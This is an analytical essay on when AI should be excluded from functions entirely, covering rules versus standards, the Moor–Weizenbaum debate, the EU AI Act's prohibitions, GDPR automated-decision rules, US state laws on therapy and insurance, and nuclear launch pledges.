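# Criteria for Excluding AI from Certain Functions Entirely

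## What it means to exclude AI from a function

Most rules about artificial intelligence set terms for its use. A regulator may require a hospital to test a diagnostic system before relying on it, or a bank to let customers appeal an automated refusal. A smaller group keeps AI out of a task altogether. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses, several nuclear-armed states have pledged that people will make any decision to launch nuclear weapons, and some engineering standards discourage or cap the use of software in the most critical safety functions.

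An exclusion is a rule that AI may not perform a given function at all, however well it does so and however closely people supervise it. A function here means a task defined by what it determines or controls, such as sentencing an offender or shutting down a reactor.

An exclusion bars AI from a function entirely, while more familiar rules allow it under certain conditions. A licensing duty lets AI perform a function once an authority has approved the system. An oversight duty lets it do so as long as a person monitors it and can intervene, and a performance threshold lets it do so once its error rate falls below a set figure. A developer can meet these conditions by applying for approval, hiring a supervisor or improving the model. An exclusion has no conditions for a developer to meet, so AI can perform the function only if someone changes the rule.

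A rule described as a prohibition may only set conditions for using AI. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in public spaces, lists several "bright-line prohibitions", including that no city should deploy a high-impact system without a charter stating its objectives, its disallowed uses and who may seek recourse. A city that writes the charter may deploy the system, so this is a licensing requirement. The EU's AI Act contains both outright bans and conditional permissions. For example, it prohibits systems that build facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, but allows "high-risk" systems subject to requirements and, for some products, third-party certification, as *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) sets out.

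*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) offers a purer example. Its "Forbidden-Boundary Principle" gives prohibitions priority over a model's performance or usefulness. In the formal version, V<sub>crit</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) equals 1 when taking action a<sub>t</sub> in situation s<sub>t</sub> would be a serious prohibited act. The software that carries out actions must then set E(a<sub>t</sub>) = 0, which means it does nothing. The condition has no term for expected benefit, so no benefit can outweigh the prohibition.

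Exclusions also differ from bans on building certain systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts prohibitions by whether they target what a system can do, what someone uses it for, or what harm results. An exclusion targets use, so the same model could be allowed to summarise a prisoner's file but not to decide on his release. Testing the model in a laboratory will not show which task a prison service uses it for. Enforcing an exclusion therefore requires examining the institution's conduct.

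### Rules, standards and the burden of proof

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of fifty-five miles an hour is a rule, while an instruction to drive safely is a standard, because someone must decide case by case what it requires. An exclusion is a rule and has the usual strengths and weaknesses of rules.

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) defines a rule as an entrenched generalization. "No dogs allowed" in a restaurant generalizes about which animals cause trouble. It is over-inclusive because it shuts out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it does not mention bears or pigs. It is a rule rather than a rule of thumb because the person at the door treats it as a reason to act even when following it does not serve its purpose. A doorkeeper who judges whether each dog will be a nuisance is applying the purpose behind the rule instead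 of the rule itself.

Cost is one reason to accept that a rule will sometimes give the wrong result. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, observes that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret, both for people planning what to do and for adjudicators judging their conduct afterwards. People are also more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A rule is therefore most worthwhile where the same question comes up often.

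If AI is banned from deciding parole, the early release of a prisoner under supervision, a parole board can comply without a statistician, and a prisoner's lawyer can often recognise a breach without auditing a model. But the ban also excludes any system that would decide better than the board, and it does nothing about a board that decides badly without AI. Anyone proposing an exclusion therefore has to explain why judging each system on its merits would produce worse results.

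Schauer supplies two arguments that could do this work. One is about error. Officials who may set a rule aside whenever it seems silly will sometimes misjudge what is silly, and a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand is better than one that makes ten, even if the six are plain to see. (He adds that one should weigh mistakes by the harm they do as well as count them.)

The argument from error can be strong when applied to AI, but its strength depends on how good the systems are and how accurately anyone can judge them. Suppose prison services propose a hundred parole systems, of which twenty would do better than the boards they replace and eighty would do worse, and a regulator judges four in five correctly. A ban blocks all hundred. The regulator approves sixteen good systems and sixteen bad ones, so the ban is better if a bad system's harm exceeds a good system's benefit. If eighty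 of the hundred are good instead, the same regulator approves sixty-four good systems and four bad ones, and the ban is better only if a bad system's harm is more than sixteen times a good system's benefit.

The other argument is about authority. Schauer points out that even if the present US Congress could improve the Constitution by rewriting it, it would not follow that Congress should have the power to do so. For some tasks, the choice of who should do them depends on more than who would do them better. An exclusion of AI could rest on such a claim, and then no regulator's success rate would count against it.

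AI developers face a similar choice when they decide how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants for its Claude models, generally favors good judgment over strict rules. It allows rules where errors would have severe consequences, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. The last condition is a useful addition to Schauer's two. If a board may use AI "where appropriate", every vendor will argue that its own case qualifies. A complete ban lets the board refuse without debating each case.

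Bright-line rules face serious objections. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) argues that blanket restrictions on particular techniques of online deception have all the drawbacks of bright-line rules and few of the benefits, and attributes such restrictions to tight budgets and pressure on regulators to act in a crisis. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025), which prefers standards to rules for copyright disputes over AI training, notes that rules about technology can go out of date quickly. Both objections apply most strongly to rules that name a technique. They apply less to an exclusion that names a function, such as parole, because the function will outlast today's models, but they still apply in part because the exclusion must define AI.

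### Six things an exclusion must specify

The rule "AI may not decide on parole" leaves six questions open, and different answers to them produce rules with little in common.

| Question | A narrow answer | A broad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the rule bind? | Parole boards | Boards, appeal courts and the companies that supply them |
| Which function does it cover? | Granting or refusing release | Also setting the conditions of release and recalling people to prison |
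| Which step in the function? | The final decision | Also the risk score and the recommendation |
| Which systems count as AI? | Models that learn from data | Any software that ranks or scores prisoners |
| What exceptions apply? | Releases that nobody opposes | None |
| When does it lapse or come up for review? | After five years, unless the legislature renews it | Never |

The narrow answers allow a board to buy a system that scores every prisoner and recommends an outcome, as long as a board member makes the final decision in contested cases, while the broad ones forbid even a spreadsheet that adds up points for previous convictions. A politician could announce either rule with the same short sentence.

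Many different parties can issue a rule excluding AI from a function, which makes it easy to overlook whom the rule binds. A statute might bind a parole board. A company's terms of use bind its customers. For example, a use policy reproduced in *SAFER* (2025), a paper on safety training for language models, prohibits users from employing AI models for "making decisions about or determining eligibility for parole or sentencing". Askell and colleagues address their few absolute prohibitions to the model itself. The company's policy does not bind a board that builds its own system, and a board that switches supplier may also get a model that was not trained to follow the same prohibitions.

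*Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, by the philosopher James Moor (1979), distinguishes two senses of making a decision that help clarify which steps a ban covers. In the narrow sense, making a decision is just selecting a course of action, as when someone picks a card. In the broad sense, it includes the investigating and weighing that lead up to the selection. A ban on deciding in the narrow sense covers only the final act that commits an institution or starts a physical process. A ban in the broad sense also covers the information and advice that come before that act, which may already have shaped much of the outcome.

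AI is also hard to define. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act identifies the systems it bans by what they do rather than by the technology they use. This helps keep the bans from becoming obsolete, but it leaves unclear whether a ban on AI covers a scoring formula that a clerk could work out on paper, such as those parole boards used long before machine learning.

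The exceptions to an exclusion can matter as much as the exclusion itself. The policy in *SAFER* bars official law enforcement applications but permits police organisations "back office" uses, including training, accounting and document summarization. Summarization can still affect law enforcement decisions if an officer acts on a summary without opening the document. An exclusion with no review date stays in force by default, whether or not anyone still believes the reason for it.

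### Wrongful uses and reserved functions

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, offered computer scientists a minimal moral imperative: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do" (Fuchs-Kittowski, 2023). Many bans on AI follow this pattern. They are wrongful-use bans, because the law condemns the purpose itself. Making sexual images of someone without consent, for example, is wrong with any tool, and AI only makes it quicker. The EU's prohibition on social scoring, the practice of rating people by their behaviour, is arguably also a wrongful-use ban, since the practice would be just as unwelcome if clerks did it by hand.

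Parole decisions, by contrast, are lawful, and somebody has to make them. If AI is barred from making them, people will continue to do so, and parole becomes a reserved function, meaning one from which the rule excludes only AI. We can tell the two cases apart by asking whether the objection would remain if a person did the same thing by hand.

Wrongful-use bans and reserved functions also call for different defences. Defenders of a wrongful-use ban have to show that the practice is wrong, and need not compare people with machines. Reserving a function for humans requires explaining why a person may do something that a machine may not, even when the machine would do it as well or better. Reserved functions are therefore harder to justify, and a long list of wrongful-use bans in a statute is no evidence that its drafters have justified reserving any function for humans.

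### Weizenbaum, Moor and the two kinds of ground

The ground for an exclusion is the reason someone offers for it. A capability-dependent ground, such as "it makes too many mistakes" or Schauer's argument from error, weakens as AI becomes more reliable or better understood. A capability-independent ground, such as an argument from authority, would still apply to a machine that never erred. Someone who bans AI on a capability-dependent ground ought to set a review date and say what evidence would justify lifting the ban, but better machines are no reason to reconsider a ban that rests on a capability-independent ground.

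The contrast goes back to Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and might even get some of them right. But he wrote that they ought not to be given such tasks, because they would always reach their answers "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought any intelligence a computer had must be alien to human concerns. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of the book, presents this as a contrast between deciding and choosing. In its account, deciding is computation that a programmer can ultimately write down, while choosing takes judgment and draws on things like emotion that no calculation includes.

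Moor replied three years later. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Computers can make decisions, in the broad sense as well as the narrow one.
2. How competently a computer makes a given kind of decision is an empirical matter, and people can gather evidence on it.
3. Given competence, whether to hand over a decision depends on whether doing so would better serve human goals and values.
4. Basic goals and values are the measure in that test, and by definition there is nothing further to measure them against.
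5. So computers should never decide what those basic goals and values, or the priorities among them, should be. Every other kind of decision is open to them in principle.

Moor supported the first premise with the example of Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, adjusted the formula's weights through play, and eventually beat a champion. He answered the objection that people merely use computers to decide by saying that it confuses the power to decide with the ability to decide. Voters give a president the power, for example, but the president still makes the decisions.

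The second premise is harder to defend for judges than for checkers players, because nobody can score a criminal sentence as a win or a loss. Moor answered that where standards are fuzzy, one examines the decision maker's justifications as well as its record. He cited MYCIN, a program that used over 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

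In support of the third premise, he gave a counterexample to each of three tempting maxims. The maxim that computers should never make decisions that people want to make would fail if a diagnostic program could save many more lives. The maxim that they should never make decisions that people make better fails because some work is so dull or dangerous that it would be right to accept a somewhat worse performance from a computer. The maxim that they should never make decisions that people cannot override would fail if computers drove far more safely than people and accidents soared whenever a passenger took over.

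On Moor's view, almost every exclusion depends on what computers can do. In 1979 he considered it an open question whether they would match people at most intellectual tasks, and by his reasoning each advance since then has weakened the case for excluding them.

Moor's argument only half succeeds as a reply to Weizenbaum, though. Moor fairly observes that an outsider can be competent, since a computer that never has an infection may be very good at treating infections. He also notes that Weizenbaum never makes clear whether "bases" means a machine's inner workings or the reasons it could give. But Weizenbaum had already conceded that the machine might be right. He claimed that being right is not enough. Evidence of competence doesn't address that claim, although Weizenbaum gave little argument for it.

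*Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's account of hard choices. Someone choosing between work as a musician and work as an accountant may find neither better. If the two were equally good, an extra $500 a year for the accountant would tip the balance, but often it does not. The options are "on a par", and even a more intelligent machine could not find the correct answer, because there isn't one. The person has to commit to one option, and in doing so decides what sort of person to be. An algorithm could easily pick, but anyone who let it would give up making that decision for themselves. Kozlovski extends the argument to societies, which must choose, for instance, whether scarce health care goes to the worst off or to those who would benefit most.

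This reason for excluding AI is backed by an argument and does not depend on how capable AI is. It is also narrower than Weizenbaum's. It supports reserving the choice of priorities for people, which is close to what Moor had already exempted, but it does not justify keeping AI from applying a priority that people have set.

The main objection to Moor's exception is that it may be impossible to draw that line. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that we cannot keep computers away from the choice of values because values are intertwined with computer decision making. For example, a parole system that recommends release below a 20% risk of reoffending strikes a different balance between liberty and public safety from one that uses 30%, and any threshold strikes some balance. If computers may not make any decision that embodies a priority among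 values, Moor's small exception would cover most of the decisions worth arguing about.

One way to rescue it is to ask who set the priority and who may revise it. A legislature could set the 20% itself and leave software to apply the figure. The software would then act on a value judgment without having made one. This works for a system with an explicit threshold, but much less well for one that takes instructions in general terms. Interviewed in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene raised this worry about machines that behave in flexible, open-ended ways, asking "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" A parole system told only to balance public safety against rehabilitation would have to decide how much weight to give each, and would apply that weighting to every prisoner who came up for release.

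## What AI and data protection law forbids or reserves for people

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) lists the uses of AI that the EU forbids. Eight prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added two more, which have applied since 2 December 2026. Article 5 binds "providers", who supply AI systems, and "deployers", who use them professionally. It does not cover systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence agency may use AI in ways that a police force may not.

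The table lists the ten prohibitions, lettered as in the amending regulation and the original article as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The last column shows the result of the by-hand test for wrongful-use bans.

| Point | Practice | Main limit on the ban | Objectionable by hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Significant harm must result or be reasonably likely | Yes |
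| (b) | Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation | Significant harm must result or be reasonably likely | Yes |
| (c) | Social scoring | The score must lead to bad treatment that is disproportionate, unjustified or in an unrelated context | Yes |
| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if based solely on profiling or personality | Yes |
| (e) | Building facial recognition databases by scraping images | Only untargeted scraping | Yes |
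| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses remain lawful | Usually not |
| (g) | Inferring race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling of lawfully acquired datasets remains lawful | Yes |
| (h) | Live facial recognition by police in public places | Three listed objectives, with authorisation | Usually not |
| (ba) | Making realistic intimate images of someone without consent | Systems with adequate safeguards remain lawful | Yes |
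| (bb) | Making child sexual abuse material | Systems with adequate safeguards remain lawful | Yes |

By this test, eight of the ten are wrongful-use bans. Tricking someone into a ruinous purchase is objectionable whether a salesman or a chatbot does it. In the Act's recitals (the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law), as published by the Council of the EU, the legislators note that consumer law already forbids unfair commercial practices, whether or not they involve AI. Scraping is a less obvious case, because nobody could do it by hand on the same scale. But a team of clerks who copied every face they could find into an index would provoke the same complaint about mass surveillance.

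The Act's bans on emotion recognition and live facial recognition come closest to reserving a function for people. Managers may still lawfully notice when their staff are miserable, and police officers may still look for wanted faces in a crowd. The legislators showed no wish to protect face-reading as a human job, but they objected to machines doing it to everyone all the time.

### Crime prediction based "solely" on profiling

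Point (d) is narrower than its usual description as a ban on predictive policing. It applies only to assessments of natural persons (human beings, not companies), so it does not cover software that flags suspicious transactions by businesses or that helps customs officers guess where smugglers have hidden drugs. The prediction must also be about a criminal offence and rest solely on profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics) or on an assessment of personality traits. The legislators' examples of such characteristics include nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

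The word "solely" decides most of the difficult cases. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) offer the example of a police system that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. That system is presumably illegal. If the system also takes other elements into account, the ban may no longer apply, but the Commission wants those elements to be "real, substantial and meaningful", so that nobody can escape the ban by adding a token fact. The article itself exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. (The guidelines do not bind anyone. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority.)

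The ban can apply to parole decisions because the Commission counts predictions of reoffending as crime prediction, including those made while someone serves a sentence. A parole score built from a prisoner's age, home district and debts would be banned. A score that also used verified records of violence in custody would probably be allowed but classed as "high-risk", with requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The Act sets no figure for how much the verified facts must contribute to the score.

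The legislators' reason is the presumption of innocence. They write in recital 42 that people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour". This ground is capability-independent, because a more accurate profile would still not be behaviour. The Commission adds some capability-dependent grounds, including that historical crime data can reinforce bias and that a model can fail to account for circumstances missing from its data. But if the presumption of innocence forbids judging people by their profile, it is not obvious why a profile may supply most of a score but not all of it.

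### Emotion recognition at work

Point (f) applies only to AI systems that infer emotions in a workplace or an educational institution. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of walking, and the Commission reads the ban as limited to such data too. The ban therefore does not cover software that rates the mood of an employee's emails from their wording alone. It also does not cover a system that detects fatigue in a pilot, because the legislators class fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions.

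Because the ban is limited to work and education, it depends on whose emotions the system infers. A shop may not use AI to infer whether its cashiers are angry, but point (f) does not stop it from doing the same to its customers. The Commission counts job applicants as workers for this purpose. An employer who uses a system in a prohibited way breaks the law even if the supplier's terms of use forbade it.

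The exception covers systems intended for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets safety as the protection of life and health, not the prevention of theft or fraud, and does not accept general monitoring of stress at work as a medical use. An employer therefore cannot qualify mood tracking for the exception by calling it a wellness programme.

*Recital 44*, on the European Commission's website, gives two reasons against using AI emotion recognition at work and in schools. The first is that the science is weak. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person varies, so the systems are unreliable and generalise badly. The second is the imbalance of power between employer and worker or between school and pupil, which makes an intrusive system more dangerous. *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a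 legal analysis from Wolters Kluwer, also connects the imbalance of power to workers' rights to data protection and to health and safety.

Better technology would weaken the argument from bad science but strengthen the argument from power, since an employer who could read workers' feelings accurately would have more power over them. The argument from power also explains the exception better. Systems too unreliable to support a manager's judgement of someone's mood are hardly more reliable when the purpose is medical, but a therapeutic use is at least supposed to benefit the person whose face is being read.

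### Live facial recognition by police

Point (h) concerns "real-time remote biometric identification", which means comparing the faces of people at a distance with a database while they are still there. It bans only the use of such systems by or for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, so companies may still sell them. Separate, looser rules cover searching recorded footage afterwards, and data protection law covers use by private businesses.

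The ban lifts where live identification is strictly necessary for one of three objectives:

- finding specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or finding missing persons;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of the serious offences listed in an annex to the Act, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

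Before police can use an AI system to look for a murder suspect at a railway station, their country must have passed a law that permits such searches. The force must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database, and persuade a judge or an independent authority that the search is necessary and proportionate. It may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person it is looking for, within limits of time and place. In an emergency, the police may start the search first and request approval within 24 hours, but if the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results. No decision that harms someone legally may rest solely on the system's output.

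For these objectives, point (h) works as a licensing requirement in member states that pass an enabling law and remains a complete ban in those that don't. Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs from it under their special arrangements with the EU.

Recital 32 again gives two kinds of reasons for restricting live identification. Errors can produce discriminatory results, and officers acting in real time have little chance to check a match. Both problems should shrink as the systems improve. But the legislators also fear that live identification will make people feel constantly watched and deter them from assembling in public, and a system that never missed a face would make those effects worse.

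### The 2026 bans and general-purpose systems

The regulation of 2026 forbids AI systems that generate or manipulate two kinds of sexual material. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is no defence. Its only exception is for people entitled under national law to handle the material, such as police investigating a crime or testers checking that a system complies.

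The legislators prohibited providers from putting a system that can make such material on the market in only two situations. In the first, making the material is the system's intended purpose, as with "nudification" apps, which undress the person in a photograph. In the second, the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification, and the system also lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse. The legislators wrote that they limited the ban because they did not want to stop providers from developing the technical capability. A ban on every system able to make such material would have covered a great many ordinary image generators.

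A general-purpose image generator is therefore lawful if its safeguards are adequate. The European Union's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output. A compliant system may still fail occasionally, and the standard will rise as safeguards improve. Providers must also correct misuse they observe or others report to them, as far as is reasonable given how they released the system. This qualification matters for open-source models, which providers cannot easily recall.

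Deployers break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. Someone who uses a badly protected generator to illustrate a cookbook does not break it, even if the generator accidentally produces something illegal.

The 2026 amendment excludes nudification apps outright but sets a performance threshold for general-purpose systems. A threshold is reasonable here because the law targets the images, and image generators have many other uses. Nobody yet knows exactly where the threshold lies. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, a press release of 2 December 2026, announced draft guidelines that are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Meanwhile, a breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

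### Whether the stated reasons amount to a criterion

Recital 28 describes the original eight prohibited practices as "particularly harmful and abusive" and contrary to EU values such as dignity, equality and democracy. The European Commission's guidelines go a little further, describing them as practices that "by their inherent nature violate fundamental rights and Union values". That description does not give readers a criterion for deciding whether a new use of AI belongs on the list of prohibited practices.

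The EU AI Act's ban on live facial recognition by police can't rest on the idea that the technology inherently violates rights, because a judge's authorisation could not then cure the violation. In recital 33, the legislators defend the exceptions by weighing an important public interest against the risks, as one would for something dangerous but occasionally worthwhile. The Commission describes high-risk systems as posing high risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and banned ones as posing "unacceptable" risks to fundamental rights and EU values. Calling a risk "unacceptable" states the legislators' conclusion without explaining how they reached it, so the word doesn't show what separates banned systems from high-risk ones.

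The recitals for individual bans are more informative, but they give no common reason. According to them, crime prediction conflicts with the presumption of innocence, emotion recognition rests partly on poor science, and scraping adds to the feeling of mass surveillance. These reasons are reasonable, but several would also count against systems that the Act allows. For instance, a tool that helps a court assess evidence can be unreliable and can affect someone's liberty, yet the Act classes it as high-risk instead of banning it.

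The history of the 2026 bans also suggests that the list of prohibitions grows by political decision. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a commentary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include such a prohibition. The Council, which represents the member states, added one in its negotiating position of March 2026, and the European Parliament included an equivalent. The legislators justified the change by the widespread use of AI systems that generate such material, although generating it was just as wrong in 2024, when they adopted the original list.

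Article 112(1) of the Act requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list of prohibitions needs amending and to report its findings to the Parliament and the Council. The Commission cannot change the list itself, because adding or removing a prohibition takes a new law. Smuha's *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act, contrasts the prohibitions with the annexes on high-risk systems, which are easier to update. No prohibition has an expiry date, not even the one based partly on the current state of emotion science.

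### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Laws that reserve a lawful task for people began in data protection, well before the AI Act. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* exposed a French government plan, known as SAFARI, to link official files through a single personal number. The scandal led to the data protection law of 6 January 1978. Article 2 barred courts from basing any decision that involved assessing human behaviour on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. It also barred public authorities and private bodies from using such processing as the *sole* basis for such a decision.

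Because of the extra word, an official could base a decision partly on a computer profile, but a judge could not use one as a basis at all. Article 47 of the current French law keeps the stricter rule for courts. Unlike most of the laws that followed, this rule covers the information and advice that come before the final decision.

The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 spread only the weaker rule. Its Article 15 gave everyone the right not to be subject to decisions with legal or other significant effects that rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The Commission had justified the article in 1990 by arguing that people should be able to take part in important decisions about them, instead of being judged on their "data shadow" alone. In 1992 it also warned that a human decision maker might give too much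 weight to a computer's apparently objective result and so abdicate responsibility.

The wish to take part is a ground for the rule that does not depend on the machine's capability, since someone may want to be heard even if the machine is usually right. The warning about responsibility fits the rule badly because it concerns an official who defers to the computer, and a ban on decisions made *solely* by computer does not obviously apply once an official has signed one.

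The current EU version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018. It applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are recruitment without human involvement and the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The article is worded as a right, but regulators and the Court of Justice treat it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

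"Solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person took part in the decision, while in the AI Act's ban on crime prediction it mainly concerns whether the prediction rested on anything besides a profile. A lender that made decisions without staff would therefore come under Article 22 even if its evidence were excellent.

The prohibition has three exceptions. A fully automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 is therefore not a strict exclusion, because in those cases a machine may make the decision as long as a human hears any complaint about it.

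In 2018 France used the exception for authorised decisions to let public bodies take more individual decisions by algorithm. The Constitutional Council, the court that reviews French legislation, accepted the change in its decision 2018-765 DC, on the condition that an authority can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case. An authority therefore may not rely exclusively on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. This is a true exclusion within a permissive law, and it is based on the opacity of such algorithms. It is capability-dependent, at least in principle, because better methods of explanation could one day meet the Council's requirement.

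The United Kingdom has since loosened the prohibition. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. Organisations may now take most significant decisions by automated means alone if they inform the person, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and offer human intervention. The stricter approach remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the EU's Article 22 as a list of permitted cases. Under the proposal, automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken the same decision.

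### Judging

The AI Act explicitly reserves a function for people in one sentence. *Recital 61* states that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not bind anyone by themselves. No article of the Act repeats this statement, and Article 5, which lists prohibited AI practices, does not mention judges.

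The binding text instead permits judicial AI on conditions. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* describes systems that assist courts as high-risk, including software that analyses the facts of a case and drafts a judgment. The 2026 regulation postponed the conditions from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from published judgments, are not high-risk.

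In recital 61, the legislators justify the high-risk classification by citing the rule of law, individual freedoms and the right to a fair trial, along with the risks of bias, error and opacity. These three risks depend on the system's capabilities, and they adequately support testing and oversight. The recital gives no separate argument for the claim that the final decision must stay human.

China's Supreme People's Court is more explicit. Its December 2022 opinion on AI in the courts bars AI from replacing judges in deciding cases, *whatever level the technology reaches*. AI output may serve only as a reference, and judges must always make the judgment and bear responsibility for it. Users may also decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

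The exclusion issued by China's highest court is among the clearest any authority has written that applies however capable AI becomes, and it is based on accountability. The same document sets a target of AI assistance throughout the judicial process by 2030. Because the document is guidance to lower courts and not a statute, the court that issued it could withdraw it. The court asserts that accountability requires a human judge but doesn't argue for it, and whether it does is a question for all exclusions based on accountability.

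### Psychotherapy and insurance denials

In August 2025 the US state of Illinois adopted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for supporting tasks such as keeping notes, but they need the client's written consent if the software records or transcribes sessions. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect clients' emotions or mental states. They must also review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

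Most of the laws on judging and automated decisions reserve only the final decision for a person. The Illinois law goes further because the conversation is much of the treatment, and a human signature at the end would not change who had conducted it. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. Someone who confides in a general-purpose chatbot is probably not receiving "therapy" under the statute, as long as nobody has offered the chatbot as a therapist.

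The stated purpose of the Illinois law is to protect people from unlicensed or unqualified providers, including "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". The law would exclude even a system that outperformed every therapist in the state, because only an individual can hold the licence. Yet the stated purpose seems to be a capability-dependent ground, since a provider can become qualified and a legislature can regulate a system. Illinois may have another reason for requiring a human therapist, such as having someone to discipline after malpractice, but the statement of purpose does not include one.

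Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, software that health insurers use to review treatment requests may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

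The explicit ban applies only to outcomes that are bad for the patient. It makes sense to be stricter about denials, because a mistaken denial can leave someone without treatment, while a mistaken approval costs the insurer money. But read literally, the rule that only a professional may determine medical necessity would also stop software from approving a treatment on the grounds that it is necessary, although the patient would have little reason to complain.

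California's reason for reserving denials for people has to be inferred from the conditions that the bill places on insurers' tools. The tools must use the patient's own clinical information, may not rely solely on data about groups, and may not replace the provider's decision-making. These conditions suggest a concern that an insurer will refuse care because of what is usual for similar patients, without looking at the individual patient. A better system could examine the individual record closely, and the bill requires insurers' tools to do so. It still reserves the denial for a human professional, and it gives no reason that would apply to a tool that met every condition.

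## Pledges that humans will make nuclear launch decisions

Nuclear-armed states' commitments on AI are mostly pledges that no regulator enforces. Several of these states have pledged that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and in December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged others to do the same. The pledges sound similar, but they cover different steps in the long process leading to the weapons' use.

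Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry orders to nuclear forces. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists NC3 functions including situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and command execution. If American satellites detected a launch, analysts would judge whether it was real and where the missiles were heading, planners would put together possible responses, and the president would pick one. Crews would then check that the order was genuine and carry it out. A rule could bar AI from any one of these steps and allow it in the others.

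### The wording of the pledges

| Commitment | Key words | Warning and advice | The decision | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, since 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Covered if "critical" | Taken for granted | Covered if "critical" |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | The same formula | Covered if "critical" | Taken for granted | Covered if "critical" |
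| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision" | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| US defence act, December 2024 | "positive human actions" | Not covered | Taken for granted | Covered |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" over NC3 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
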